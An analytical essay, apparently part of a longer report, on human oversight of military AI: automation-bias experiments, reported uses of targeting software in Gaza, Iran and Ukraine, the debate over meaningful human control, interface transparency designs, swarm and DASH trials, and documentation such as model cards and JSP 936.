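Accidents cannot show how often people go along with a machine that is wrong, since successful corrections rarely make the news. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from a few visible features whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten more aircraft in partly obscured images, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could accept or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

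People switched their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew the least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge causes overconfidence in AI and that more knowledge corrects it. However, their sample contained few experts, as only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

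The participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, where guessing would have given 50%. Someone that close to guessing does well to accept advice from a thoroughly tested source. The switching rate measures how much people relied on advice, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to the military case in May 2025, when they ran the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, and counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could verify the answer. Across all these rounds, including those where the AI's advice was correct, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. In a statistical model that covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores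 and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

The two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that training reduces over-reliance without reducing distrust. Both rates look too high, though. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their 1,592 rounds for the public are about as many as all the easy rounds in which those 702 people received AI advice. If the count includes people who were already right and kept their answer, it greatly overstates how often people rejected correct advice.

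The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but it has several possible causes. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against the public's 52%, and they took part three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. The experiment also had limits. No one's life depended on the answers, and the design could not test whether people miss things that a system fails to flag. Wrong advice was common, whereas a fielded system might err once in hundreds of cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An operator who has approved 300 correct recommendations in a row may be worse at catching the next error than a cadet who expects some of the advice to be wrong.

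### Reports from Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

Recent wars provide more realistic evidence than the experiments do, but much of it comes from anonymous sources in news reports, and nobody outside the armed forces involved can check the records.

Israel used Lavender, a system that searches databases for suspected militants, to recommend targets in Gaza, but how its officers reviewed the recommendations is not well established. Keating recounts a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on unnamed intelligence officers, that early in the war personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. According to other early reports, operators spent only seconds on each target, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders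 had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

That correction would shift responsibility without improving the outcome. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, a list of 1,000 names contains about 100 mistakes. Commanders who accept the list at that error rate have accepted some of those mistakes before a reviewer opens any file, no matter how long the review takes.

One of the first day's strikes in Iran hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the cause was probably outdated data in the targeting system, and that Maven's part in it remains in question. He also relays Bloomberg's report that Palantir has since changed the software to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. None of this establishes how long anyone looked at the school's entry, or whether a person looked at it that day.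 If the data were out of date, ten more minutes with the same file would probably not have revealed the error, because a reviewer would have needed a recent image or a report from someone who knew the town.

Ukraine's Avengers software analyses drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief. People validate the targets and decide which are worth scarce munitions, and officials insist that the software only filters. At the maximum rate, one reviewer working around the clock would have about 50 seconds per item. Many of these detections will never lead to a strike, so the real burden may be much lighter. But the piece also describes front-line units at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, which cannot easily spare people for checking.

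The Cipher Brief asks when validation of this kind becomes a fiction and points to Gaza for an answer. It gives no measurements from Ukrainian units, such as the time spent on each target or the share that reviewers reject. Its evidence supports a strong suspicion that review in Ukraine is sometimes nominal, but cannot show how often. A rejection rate would be especially useful, because reviewers who reject almost nothing from a system known to be wrong 10% of the time are not catching its errors.

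### Remedies and their limits

Adding a second reviewer helps only if that person has separate evidence. If two reviewers each miss one wrong target in five and their errors are independent, both will miss the same one in only one case in 25, but the rate stays close to one in five if both rely on the same outdated record. The change to Maven has the same limit, since a second pass through stored intelligence will help only when it turns up something that is more recent or contradicts the first reading.

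Several sources can also agree and be wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire, and his men wounded two fellow Rangers. No software was involved. Men who have just heard that the enemy is near are likely to interpret movement as hostile, so the reports were probably less independent than they may have seemed.

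Another remedy is to spend more time on doubtful cases. Without taking more time in total, the reviewer with 86 seconds per target could spend 30 seconds on each of 900 clear ones and almost ten minutes on each of the other 100. But a person or a system must sort the cases correctly, and a building with an outdated file can look clear and would then get only 30 seconds. The remedy also does not help a crew facing an incoming missile.

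With adjustable autonomy, people change how much the machine does as conditions change. Hawley's main criticism of Patriot's automatic mode is that it was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement without taking over the whole of it. Aegis offers finer control. Its crew can switch on separate rules for identifying tracks, for clearing false ones from the display and for firing. But every extra setting is something else to remember, and the F-18 was lost because a director lost track of which mode his batteries were in. (What the display should have shown him is a question of interface design.)

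*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, lists when live supervision may be impossible: an enemy blocks communications, the system must respond too fast for a person to keep up, there are too many systems to watch, or the information is too complex for a person to process. If nobody can intervene during the engagement, people can control the system only through limits set in advance, which can include conditions under which it must abort.

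Boardman and McNeish, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, draw on the NATO research behind the conditions for human control described earlier. Their version has six dimensions, each a matter of degree, and they say explicitly that a person can influence a system by setting bounds beforehand. By this account, the drone operator keeps some influence after the video fails if she or her commander chose the bounds well. Doing so requires them to foresee moral and legal contingencies, such as an ambulance entering the permitted area after it is set, as well as technical ones.

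Training and formal qualification help with the steps people perform. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, renewed when a system changes. The West Point results suggest that some kind of preparation may reduce over-reliance. But training cannot lengthen a missile's flight time or restore a broken communications link.

### The dispute over human control

Advocates of stronger human control begin with the danger of what diplomats now call "nominal" control. Boardman and McNeish describe this as placing a person in the system mainly to satisfy a policy, without the time, understanding or power to change what happens. That person may take the blame for decisions they could not influence. In September 2026, witnesses similarly told the US Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,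 critics warn*).

Ramos would keep a human decision in all lethal ground combat. He thinks software that compares images with statistical patterns cannot judge whether a child crouching beside a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. He draws on British targeting practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still split a coalition or turn local people against it. Summers accepts that Western forces cannot keep their present oversight at machine speed, and concludes that they should redesign it.

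The strongest argument against requiring human approval comes from air defence. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that in a mass attack, requiring that approval could cause more civilian and military deaths than supervised automatic fire. Supporters of stronger control can largely accept this. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, and Summers notes that automated air defences operate within narrow limits that people have set. The disagreement is therefore mostly about cluttered places where civilians live. People can also misread a scene in such places, as Ramos's own platoon did, so his case needs evidence beyond his own experience that they do so less often than machines would.

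Boardman and McNeish report that several states find the phrase "meaningful human control" too ambiguous for law or policy. Breaking oversight into timed steps would make the phrase more precise, because inspectors could then ask how long reviewers had and what other evidence they could consult.

Others would put the main safeguard before use. The engineer and former Navy pilot Mary Cummings has argued for certifying autonomous weapons rather than relying on human control at the moment of attack. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, makes a related case for certification before the government awards a contract. ARI regards brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to an enemy's tricks as design problems that no operator can fix, and says the conditions for oversight are largely settled once a system is in service. Ding's account of the unpatched Patriot supports this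 view. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger is people relying too much on the machines they work with. The two positions are compatible if certifiers test the weapon together with its crew.

Patriot's history is also the best objection to certification. The system entered service with sensible limits on its automatic mode, and the Army abandoned them after one apparently successful war. Certification depends on crews using the system in a particular way, and commanders under fire have strong reasons to use it differently. Certifying targeting software also would not have updated the file on a school. Certification can exclude weapons that nobody could supervise, but somebody still has to enforce its conditions afterwards.

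Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. The UK discussion has not yet become policy, and Britain's stated position, as quoted by Boardman and McNeish, is still to oppose systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". That wording might allow a change, since officials could argue that setting limits before launch counts as involvement.

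Their case is strongest where jamming has made live control impossible. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link. An army that insists on a working link may lose the drone, the target and perhaps the operator. The Cipher Brief mentions a brigade that reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in one week.

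But an enemy's indifference to oversight does not affect whether a weapon can tell a tank from a tractor, or its own side's tank from the enemy's. A senior US special operations officer, also quoted by Semafor, said troops must be careful that AI delivers violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". The three people who died in the Patriot shootdowns were allied aircrew. Officials who want to drop human target selection would have to specify the targets and places, and show how often the weapon picks the wrong object there. An interceptor over open country might pass such a test long before a drone that hunts vehicles near a front line where both armies drive the same models.

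## What must an interface show for a machine to work as a teammate?

The drone operator in the European Defence Agency's scenario has a human partner as well as a machine. The human partner can help her because he knows what she is trying to do and what she can't see.

The drone's interface is only a control panel, which sends the operator's commands to the machine and reports the machine's state. A human-machine team, in which people and an autonomous system share a task and depend on each other's actions, needs more from its interface. The operator must be able to tell the machine her goal, as well as which function to switch on, and see what it will do in response. She and the machine have to work from the same plan. When jamming, fatigue or a new order changes who should do what, the interface has to let her divide the work again mid-task. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical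 Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) cites a 2018 framework with similar principles: transparency, two-way communication, and authority that the operator directs.

Armies already have a routine for people to exchange intent. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at US Army research organisations, describe how subordinates first restate the mission and the commander's intent. Later, in a "back briefing", they explain which routes and formations they will use and how they will manage the risks. The commander can correct a misunderstanding before anyone moves. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without such face-to-face briefings, and an American A-10 attacked US Marines by mistake.

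A machine can roughly replicate a back briefing by drawing its planned route and listing the assumptions behind it. But a subordinate can also answer questions the commander thinks of on the spot, while an ordinary display shows only the information its designers expected the commander to need.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Besides its interview method, the MITRE design guide by McDermott and colleagues contains general requirements for human-machine teams, drawn from published research and grouped under ten themes. Observability, predictability and directability matter most from moment to moment, and each can take a simple form on a screen.

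Observability means people can see what the machine is doing, how far it has got and what information it is using. In one of the guide's examples, the user of a planning system can open a calculation to see how much weight each factor carried. The equivalent for the fictional drone would be an outline around the vehicle it is tracking, which disappears if the tracker loses the vehicle.

Predictability means people can tell what the machine will do next. Auto-GCAS, a system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground, displays two chevrons that move towards each other as the danger grows. When their tips touch, the system takes over. The pilot can see how long she has left to pull up herself, without reading a number or knowing how the computer worked it out.

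Directability means people can change the machine's priorities, actions or share of the work. With plan locking, for example, a planner marks the parts of a plan that must not change, such as a unit's position, and the software plans around them. The planner can then correct one mistake and keep the rest of the machine's work. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode gave its crews few such controls.

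All three become much harder when communications fail. McDermott and colleagues recommend that the system warn its operator of early signs that the link is failing, then show the vehicle's projected position and estimate when contact will resume. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes a more detailed proposal by two other researchers. In their design, a red cross on the map marks where and when contact ended, and another marks the vehicle's destination at that moment. A new dashed line shows where the vehicle is programmed to go without contact, and a circle marks where it will go once contact returns.

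With such a display, the drone operator would have known where to expect her drone, although she still couldn't have called it off. But the screen would have to make clear that the lines were projections from old data.

The guide is less useful as a set of testable requirements. It requires automation to match the operator's expectations "under all circumstances", which no trial could demonstrate. Some of its requirements also conflict. The interface has to report the automation's goals, status, actions, progress, processes, difficulties and responsibilities, while using few windows and keeping the operator's mental burden low. The machine must always remain subordinate to its operator, yet designers should consider giving it the final authority in some time-critical decisions. They might do so for a system like Auto-GCAS, because a pilot who has blacked out cannot approve a pull-up.

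McDermott and colleagues expected engineers to adapt the list to each system, so settling these conflicts falls to the engineers. They also supplied a questionnaire for users to rate a system's observability and other qualities as high, medium or low. It is an easy way to collect complaints, but a pilot may rate a system's predictability highly and still guess its next move wrongly. In 2018 they wrote that designers of operational systems rarely used the plentiful published guidance on human-machine teaming.

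### The transparency model

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model for deciding what the screen should show. They adapted Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows about the surroundings, to describe what an interface should reveal about the agent. An "agent" here is software that makes plans or acts on its own within a task.

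| Level | What the interface shows | Display example from Chen and colleagues | Possible display for the fictional drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, state and proposed action | A dashed line for a proposed route, which becomes solid when the operator confirms it | An outline around the chosen vehicle and the planned approach to it |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints behind the action | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner, and fainter icons for those less suited to the task | A warning that dust is hiding part of the vehicle |
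| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | A wider band around a projected path where the vehicle may not follow it closely | A range for the chance of a hit in the present conditions |

The icons at level 2 show how a display can explain a choice without a paragraph of text. Suppose the software proposes sending a distant drone when another is much nearer. An operator who sees only the map may think the proposal is a mistake and override it. If the nearer drone's icon is large but faint, she can see that it would arrive first but lacks the right equipment.

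Endsley's levels build on each other, because people cannot understand what they have not perceived. Chen and colleagues argue that an interface does not always need to show all three of their own levels. When time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action and the expected result, not the reasons.

The aim is calibrated trust, so a good display should make people trust an unreliable agent less. Besides misuse and disuse, Chen and colleagues list a failure in which the operator recognises that a suggestion is incorrect but replaces it with another mistake. An interface must therefore help people spot errors and give them the information to choose something better.

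Uncertainty is the hardest part to display. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a hundred. Chen and colleagues found that researchers had not settled on the best way to show such figures. They suggested showing ranges or pictures instead of single probabilities, and training people to read very high and very low probabilities. In an air-traffic study they reviewed, a picture of the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading helped people more than a single probability did. Adding the projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

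They also recommended presenting military outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, because people tend to take bigger risks when choosing between losses. This advice is doubtful for weapons, because a commander who sees "90% chance of success" cannot tell whether the other 10% means a crater in an empty field or a hit on an ambulance. A weapon's display would also have to show the likely failures.

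Most of the 2014 model concerns what the machine shows the person. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues, 2017) briefly outlines a later version that adds transparency about teamwork. McDermott and colleagues give a simple example of two-way exchange, a planning window in which the planner and the software each list the three threats they rank highest. If the lists differ, the planner can find out why before committing forces to the plan. She may have fresh intelligence that the software lacks, or she may have overlooked something in the data.

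### Calling a play

Playbook interfaces, which Miller and colleagues developed in 2005, take their name from team sports. A "play" is a template for a common manoeuvre that both the operator and the planning software have available in advance. Chen and colleagues describe how this works in IMPACT, a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles at once:

1. The operator calls a play, often with a short spoken command, or the software suggests one.
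2. The planning software chooses vehicles and works out a plan.
3. The screen shows the proposal, along with its reasons and expected outcome.
4. The operator accepts it, changes parts of it or calls a different play.

Because the operator and the software already share the template, the operator can convey a lot of intent in a few words. She does not have to steer each vehicle, but she can still change a route or swap one drone for another, which gives her finer control than a choice between manual and automatic.

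The template can also hide a misunderstanding. Suppose an operator calls a play named "search the road" and assumes that the vehicles will stay on the road, but the template lets them cut through a village. She would give an instruction she didn't intend every time she used the play, so the screen has to show the boundaries as well as the name. There may also be no play for a situation that nobody foresaw. The operator then has to build one or take over individual vehicles, probably when she is already busy.

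In these designs the operator decides how to divide the work. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose that the machine's authority should instead rise and fall with conditions. They simulated a one-hour planning session for a cyberattack on air-defence servers in a coastal city, where the attack might also cut hospital data links. With their chosen weights, the rule is:

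change in the machine's authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The simulation starts with trust at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35. The three terms are then 0.18, 0.0875 and 0.0875, so the machine's authority grows at a rate of 0.18 despite the danger to the hospital. Authority would fall at those levels of trust and awareness only if uncertainty exceeded 1.07. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, as the starting values suggest, it cannot reduce the machine's authority until trust or awareness drops.

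The simulated session went badly in a way that fits this arithmetic. Trust and awareness improved for the first half-hour, and the machine's authority rose. Then trust collapsed too fast for the oversight rules to reduce that authority gradually, so the authority dropped abruptly. A real planner would have suddenly had to take back the work at the worst moment, which is the takeover problem Bainbridge described. The workload equation also looks wrong. Maathuis and Cools describe one of its terms as the relief that automation provides, but the published formula makes workload grow faster as the machine does more.

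Maathuis and Cools ran the simulation without human participants and assumed all its values, so it is not evidence of how planners behave. It is still a useful warning about automatic rules for sharing work. A programme that adopts such a rule should check what happens at extreme values, and show the operator a coming change of authority early enough for her to prepare.

### Results from simulators

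In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested transparency in a simulation of the kind of work IMPACT is meant to support. Participants acted as an operator directing several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

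As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found the interface more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase. This was encouraging because earlier studies had found that transparency helped people but also added to their workload and slowed them down.

It applies, though, to mistakes that people can catch with outside information, which participants could compare with the agent's plan. A reviewer with only an outdated file on a building has no such check, and a clear explanation based on that file could make a wrong recommendation more convincing. As with the West Point cadets, frequent errors may also have kept participants alert. Because the error rate was the same at every level of transparency, the rise in trust is not in itself an improvement. The better performance is stronger evidence that people were choosing more carefully.

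*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies of interfaces built on the same model. Transparency again improved performance without necessarily adding to people's sense of workload. Trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and displaying uncertainty did not raise it further. People whose trust is well calibrated might respond this way, because a warning about uncertainty gives them no reason to trust an agent more, but people who ignored the warning would produce the same result.

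Understanding a machine better does not always make the team perform better. Maathuis and Cools cite a simulated search-and-rescue experiment in which structured lessons improved people's understanding of the robot they worked with, but not necessarily the team's performance.

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues went further and tested software as a crew member. In an experiment they published in 2018, three-member teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets and communicated by text message. One person navigated and another took the photographs. The pilot was a software agent in ten teams, an inexperienced person in another ten, and an experimenter who knew the task well in the remaining ten. The participants were mostly university students.

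Over whole missions, teams with the software pilot did as well as teams of novices, but they were less efficient at handling each target. Teams with the experienced pilot did better than both on most measures. A related analysis found that members of teams with the software pilot volunteered less information to each other. An experienced crew member often knows what a colleague will need and sends it before the colleague asks, as the drone operator's partner did. The software could fly the aircraft and exchange messages, but it was poor at anticipating what its teammates needed. Language models have since made written conversation between people and software much easier, so the same experiment with a current system might come out differently. But fluent messages could still arrive too late to be useful, after the photographer has passed the target.

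### Trials with trained operators

The best evidence for playbook interfaces comes from field exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at US Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) examined whether one person could direct a large mixed group of robots on a real mission without becoming overloaded. A "swarm commander" chose plays for ground and air vehicles and made small adjustments. Oregon State University, where Adams works, reports that the number of vehicles grew with each multiday exercise, to more than 100 in the last one. The commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

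The commanders completed their missions, often in difficult heat or cold and wind. According to IEEE Spectrum, they were overloaded only 3% of the time in one particularly demanding exercise. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, however, Adams says that estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time.

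Three per cent of an hour is just under two minutes, but commanders are most likely to be overloaded when several things go wrong at once, which is also when a mistake would matter most. Ratings taken every ten minutes could miss a period of overload that began and ended between two ratings. An overall percentage therefore needs a second figure showing how well the commander performed during the overloaded minutes.

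The swarm results still carry more weight than most of the simulator studies on one point, because they show that a person can launch and direct more than 100 real vehicles among buildings, which many people had doubted. The result applies to trained commanders using a purpose-built interface, not to an infantry soldier who has to direct a swarm on top of his other duties. The commanders were also in an exercise, where they faced no danger from an enemy. The result comes partly from people with a professional interest in such interfaces. Hamell and Walker work for the company SIFT, and Hamell had earlier co-written a paper on a flexible interface for delegating work to drones.

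In 2025, the US Air Force brought serving personnel and software companies together in Las Vegas for a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in April where developers built small software tools for battle management. The next two experiments compared what people and machines produced.

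Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines in the second experiment made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. The Pentagon says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case, 70% of recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also reports hallucinations, which are false outputs that look plausible.

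The third experiment, in September, dealt with courses of action, which are outline plans that account for factors such as risk, fuel, time and routes. In initial results from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard.

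This difference is striking, but it compares the best machine with typical people. It also depends on who judged the plans, what they counted as viable, and whether they knew which plans came from software. The Air Force's figures of 19 minutes and less than one minute imply a reduction of about 95%, but the same account describes machines as "up to 90% faster", so the times and the percentage probably come from different comparisons.

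Even if the real advantage were much smaller, a staff with this software could still consider plans that it would otherwise have had no time to write. But the headline figures don't measure how well people and software worked as a team. To assess that, the Air Force would need to measure how often officers rejected the 3% of plans that were bad, how long they took, and whether they could explain the plan they chose.

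Designs for future command posts go further than these trials. Madison and colleagues propose OpsVision, an interface in which a commander and staff would use speech, text and gestures to explore a three-dimensional picture of the battlefield. Officers would do their own tasks in a "work" mode and come together around a shared picture in an "integration" mode. The design is notional, and they do not present it as tested.

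An officer could ask an assistant built on a language model, in ordinary words, why it had ruled out the northern route. Maps and icons don't allow this, and the exchange might come closer to a subordinate's back briefing. But a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in how the planning software reached its answer. The assistant would have to link each reason to the map, report or calculation behind it so that the officer could check it. Trials of such assistants should measure how often their explanations are true, as well as how useful officers find them.

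### When an explanation takes too long

Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload because people would have more to read, but Mercado and colleagues found no increase. Both can be right, since an explanation doesn't add work if it replaces another task.

The air-defence crew from the previous section had 30 seconds to stop a launch and needed 31, including 20 for a call to a neighbouring radar. Suppose a new display shows them that radar's track and takes six seconds to read. If it replaces the call, they need 17 seconds and can stop the launch, but if they still make the call, they need 37 and are later than before. Designers have to find out whether crews would stop making the call, which will depend partly on whether they trust the display.

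Small cues can help users under pressure. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Rovira and others in which colours showed how reliable the software's information was: green for reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who saw the colours than among those who had only the software's advice. A colour takes almost no time to read and shows the user where to look more closely. Chen and colleagues also review a design that combines five kinds of evidence about trust in one icon. They warn that the icon has too many combinations to remember, and that two of them can look nearly identical.

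In a planning room, staff have time to open a calculation, compare alternatives and ask what would happen if a bridge were closed, but they can't do this for every plan. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, a commander would need 50 minutes to review the solutions to one problem and nearly 17 hours to review them all. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that forces would carry out only some of the many plans a machine explores. Software therefore has to filter the plans people see, and whoever sets the ranking makes part of the decision. If the software ranks plans by speed, a slower plan with less danger to civilians might never be shown.

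McDermott and colleagues ask for options that differ in operationally important ways. Three plans with different risks would be more useful to a commander than 300 variations on the same route. The screen should also show which factors the ranking left out. In their example, a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and alerts the pilot that it did not account for wind.

Timing also matters. In another of their examples, an assistant alerts an operator at once when she misses a critical step in a life-critical procedure, but holds new sensor information for two minutes until the procedure is over. This works only if the software can judge which messages are urgent. A report of friendly troops in the target area could arrive as "new sensor information", and a two-minute delay might kill them. Commanders would have to decide in advance which messages may always interrupt.

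Much of the explanation can come before the mission. An operator who has studied the drone's reasoning in training can do without a full explanation during an attack, but she still needs to know whether it is tracking the right vehicle and whether the dust is worse than anything in its tests. The interface can save the full reasons for the review afterwards, when she and her instructor have time to read them. This works only if her training covered the software version she is using and an alert warns her when conditions go outside the range she trained for.

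### Does the word "teammate" mislead?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for years that designers should build powerful tools for people to control, and should stop treating machines as teammates. On this view, calling a machine a teammate implies qualities it lacks. A human teammate notices when a colleague is tired, volunteers warnings, shares the danger and can be held accountable for his actions. A soldier who thinks of a drone as a teammate may assume that it would warn her if something were wrong, and so take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is.

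Some of the field's methods encourage such expectations. McDermott and colleagues suggest asking operators what they would want from an intelligent robot "like C-3PO", the *Star Wars* android. They also suggest asking what the robot should not do, but the first question still invites people to imagine a character. They also write several requirements that the automation shall "understand" its role or the user's goals. Testers cannot check understanding directly, so a more useful requirement would specify behavior they can check, such as asking for confirmation when an order contradicts the mission plan.

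Defenders of the team approach can concede all of this and still argue, with good reason, that the operator and the drone depend on each other, whatever anyone calls them. She relies on the tracker to stay with the vehicle she chose, and it works safely only if she switches it on away from her own troops. An engineer who thinks of the drone as a tool may supply a good switch but forget that she needs to know when the tracker has changed targets. McDermott and colleagues therefore tell designers to understand how people and automation depend on each other, and they want appropriate trust rather than maximum trust.

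The experiments support this reply more than they support the word "teammate". Playbook commanders succeeded with a vocabulary of shared plans and a way to adjust them. Mercado's participants did better when they could see more of what the agent was doing. Neither group had to regard the machine as a colleague, and in the teams with a software pilot, the software fell well short of being one. But these studies did not compare two groups using the same interface, one calling it a teammate and the other a tool, so they cannot settle whether the word itself leads people to trust a machine too much.

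A programme can avoid much of the argument by listing each point where the person depends on the machine or the machine depends on the person. For each one, it can specify what the screen must show, how soon, and what the person can change. The fictional drone's list would include the moment when a vehicle disappears behind smoke. The interface would have to show that the tracker had lost the vehicle, what the drone would do next, and how many seconds the operator had to redirect it. If the link might fail first, she would need to know before take-off what the drone would do.

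## What do operators and commanders need in writing about an AI system?

A drone operator has to learn from a document what her drone will do when the link fails. Her commander has to decide whether to use the drone at all, so he needs different information. An intelligence officer who receives a report that software helped to write needs to know how much of it came from the software.

The operator's document should cover the machine's modes, the conditions it works in, the signs that it is failing and what it will then do on its own. In *Future Tech*, a series from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), John Babick lists questions that a destroyer's second-in-command would ask about AI on board. One is "Will it work when the satellite link drops?", which a manual can answer. Another is whether sailors will trust the AI enough to use it while still thinking for themselves.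 A manual can't settle that, but a frank list of known failures would help.

Commanders need to know how often a tracker makes each kind of mistake in the conditions they expect to face, how many trials that figure is based on, and how well the same crews do without the tracker. The statement that it is "90% accurate" is of little use to them because it leaves all of this out. At the Seoul session that Helmer and colleagues summarised, Michael Boardman said that ways of communicating test results to users and decision-makers would be key to decisions about risk.

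Readers of an AI-assisted report may never see the system that helped produce it. They need to know which statements came from software, what sources it used, who checked the statements and how sure the checker was. They cannot work this out from the prose, because a language model writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong.

### The available forms

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) defines software broadly enough to include manuals. Under that definition, a supplier who delivers working code without a usable manual has delivered only part of the software.

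Most of the newer forms come from civilian AI research. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents about a trained model. The cards' main innovation was to report errors separately for different groups and conditions. One example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for younger and older men and women. When AI companies release a major model, they now also publish a much longer "system card", mostly about the model's abilities and dangers.

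In 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a British research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a different kind of system card, for AI that national security agencies buy from outside suppliers. The card would put legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical information in one place so that an agency could judge the product.

The US Defense Department released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. Its main part is an assessment called SHIELD, which guides project teams from their first plans to monitoring in service and has them log their decisions. The process is voluntary, so the toolkit's formal status is weak evidence of how many programmes use it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a strategy for faster AI adoption and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", according to the Israeli news site Ynetnews.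 It is uncertain how much influence the toolkit has had since then.

| Document | Contents | Main reader | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's manual | Modes, controls, warnings, emergency procedures | Operator | Long-established practice |
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, what it contains, how they cleaned it, suitable uses, upkeep | Engineer or tester | Voluntary |
| Model card | Intended use, test and training data, measures of performance, results by group or condition, caveats | Engineer or buyer | Voluntary |
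| CETaS system card | Legal, supply-chain, performance, security and ethical information on a bought-in system | Buyer | Proposal from 2024 |
| US toolkit | Questions for each stage of a project, and a log of the answers | Project team | Voluntary from the start; present influence uncertain |
| JSP 936 records | Operating context, assumptions, known errors, test evidence, notices that AI was used | Risk owner, operator or recipient | Binding on Ministry of Defence staff |

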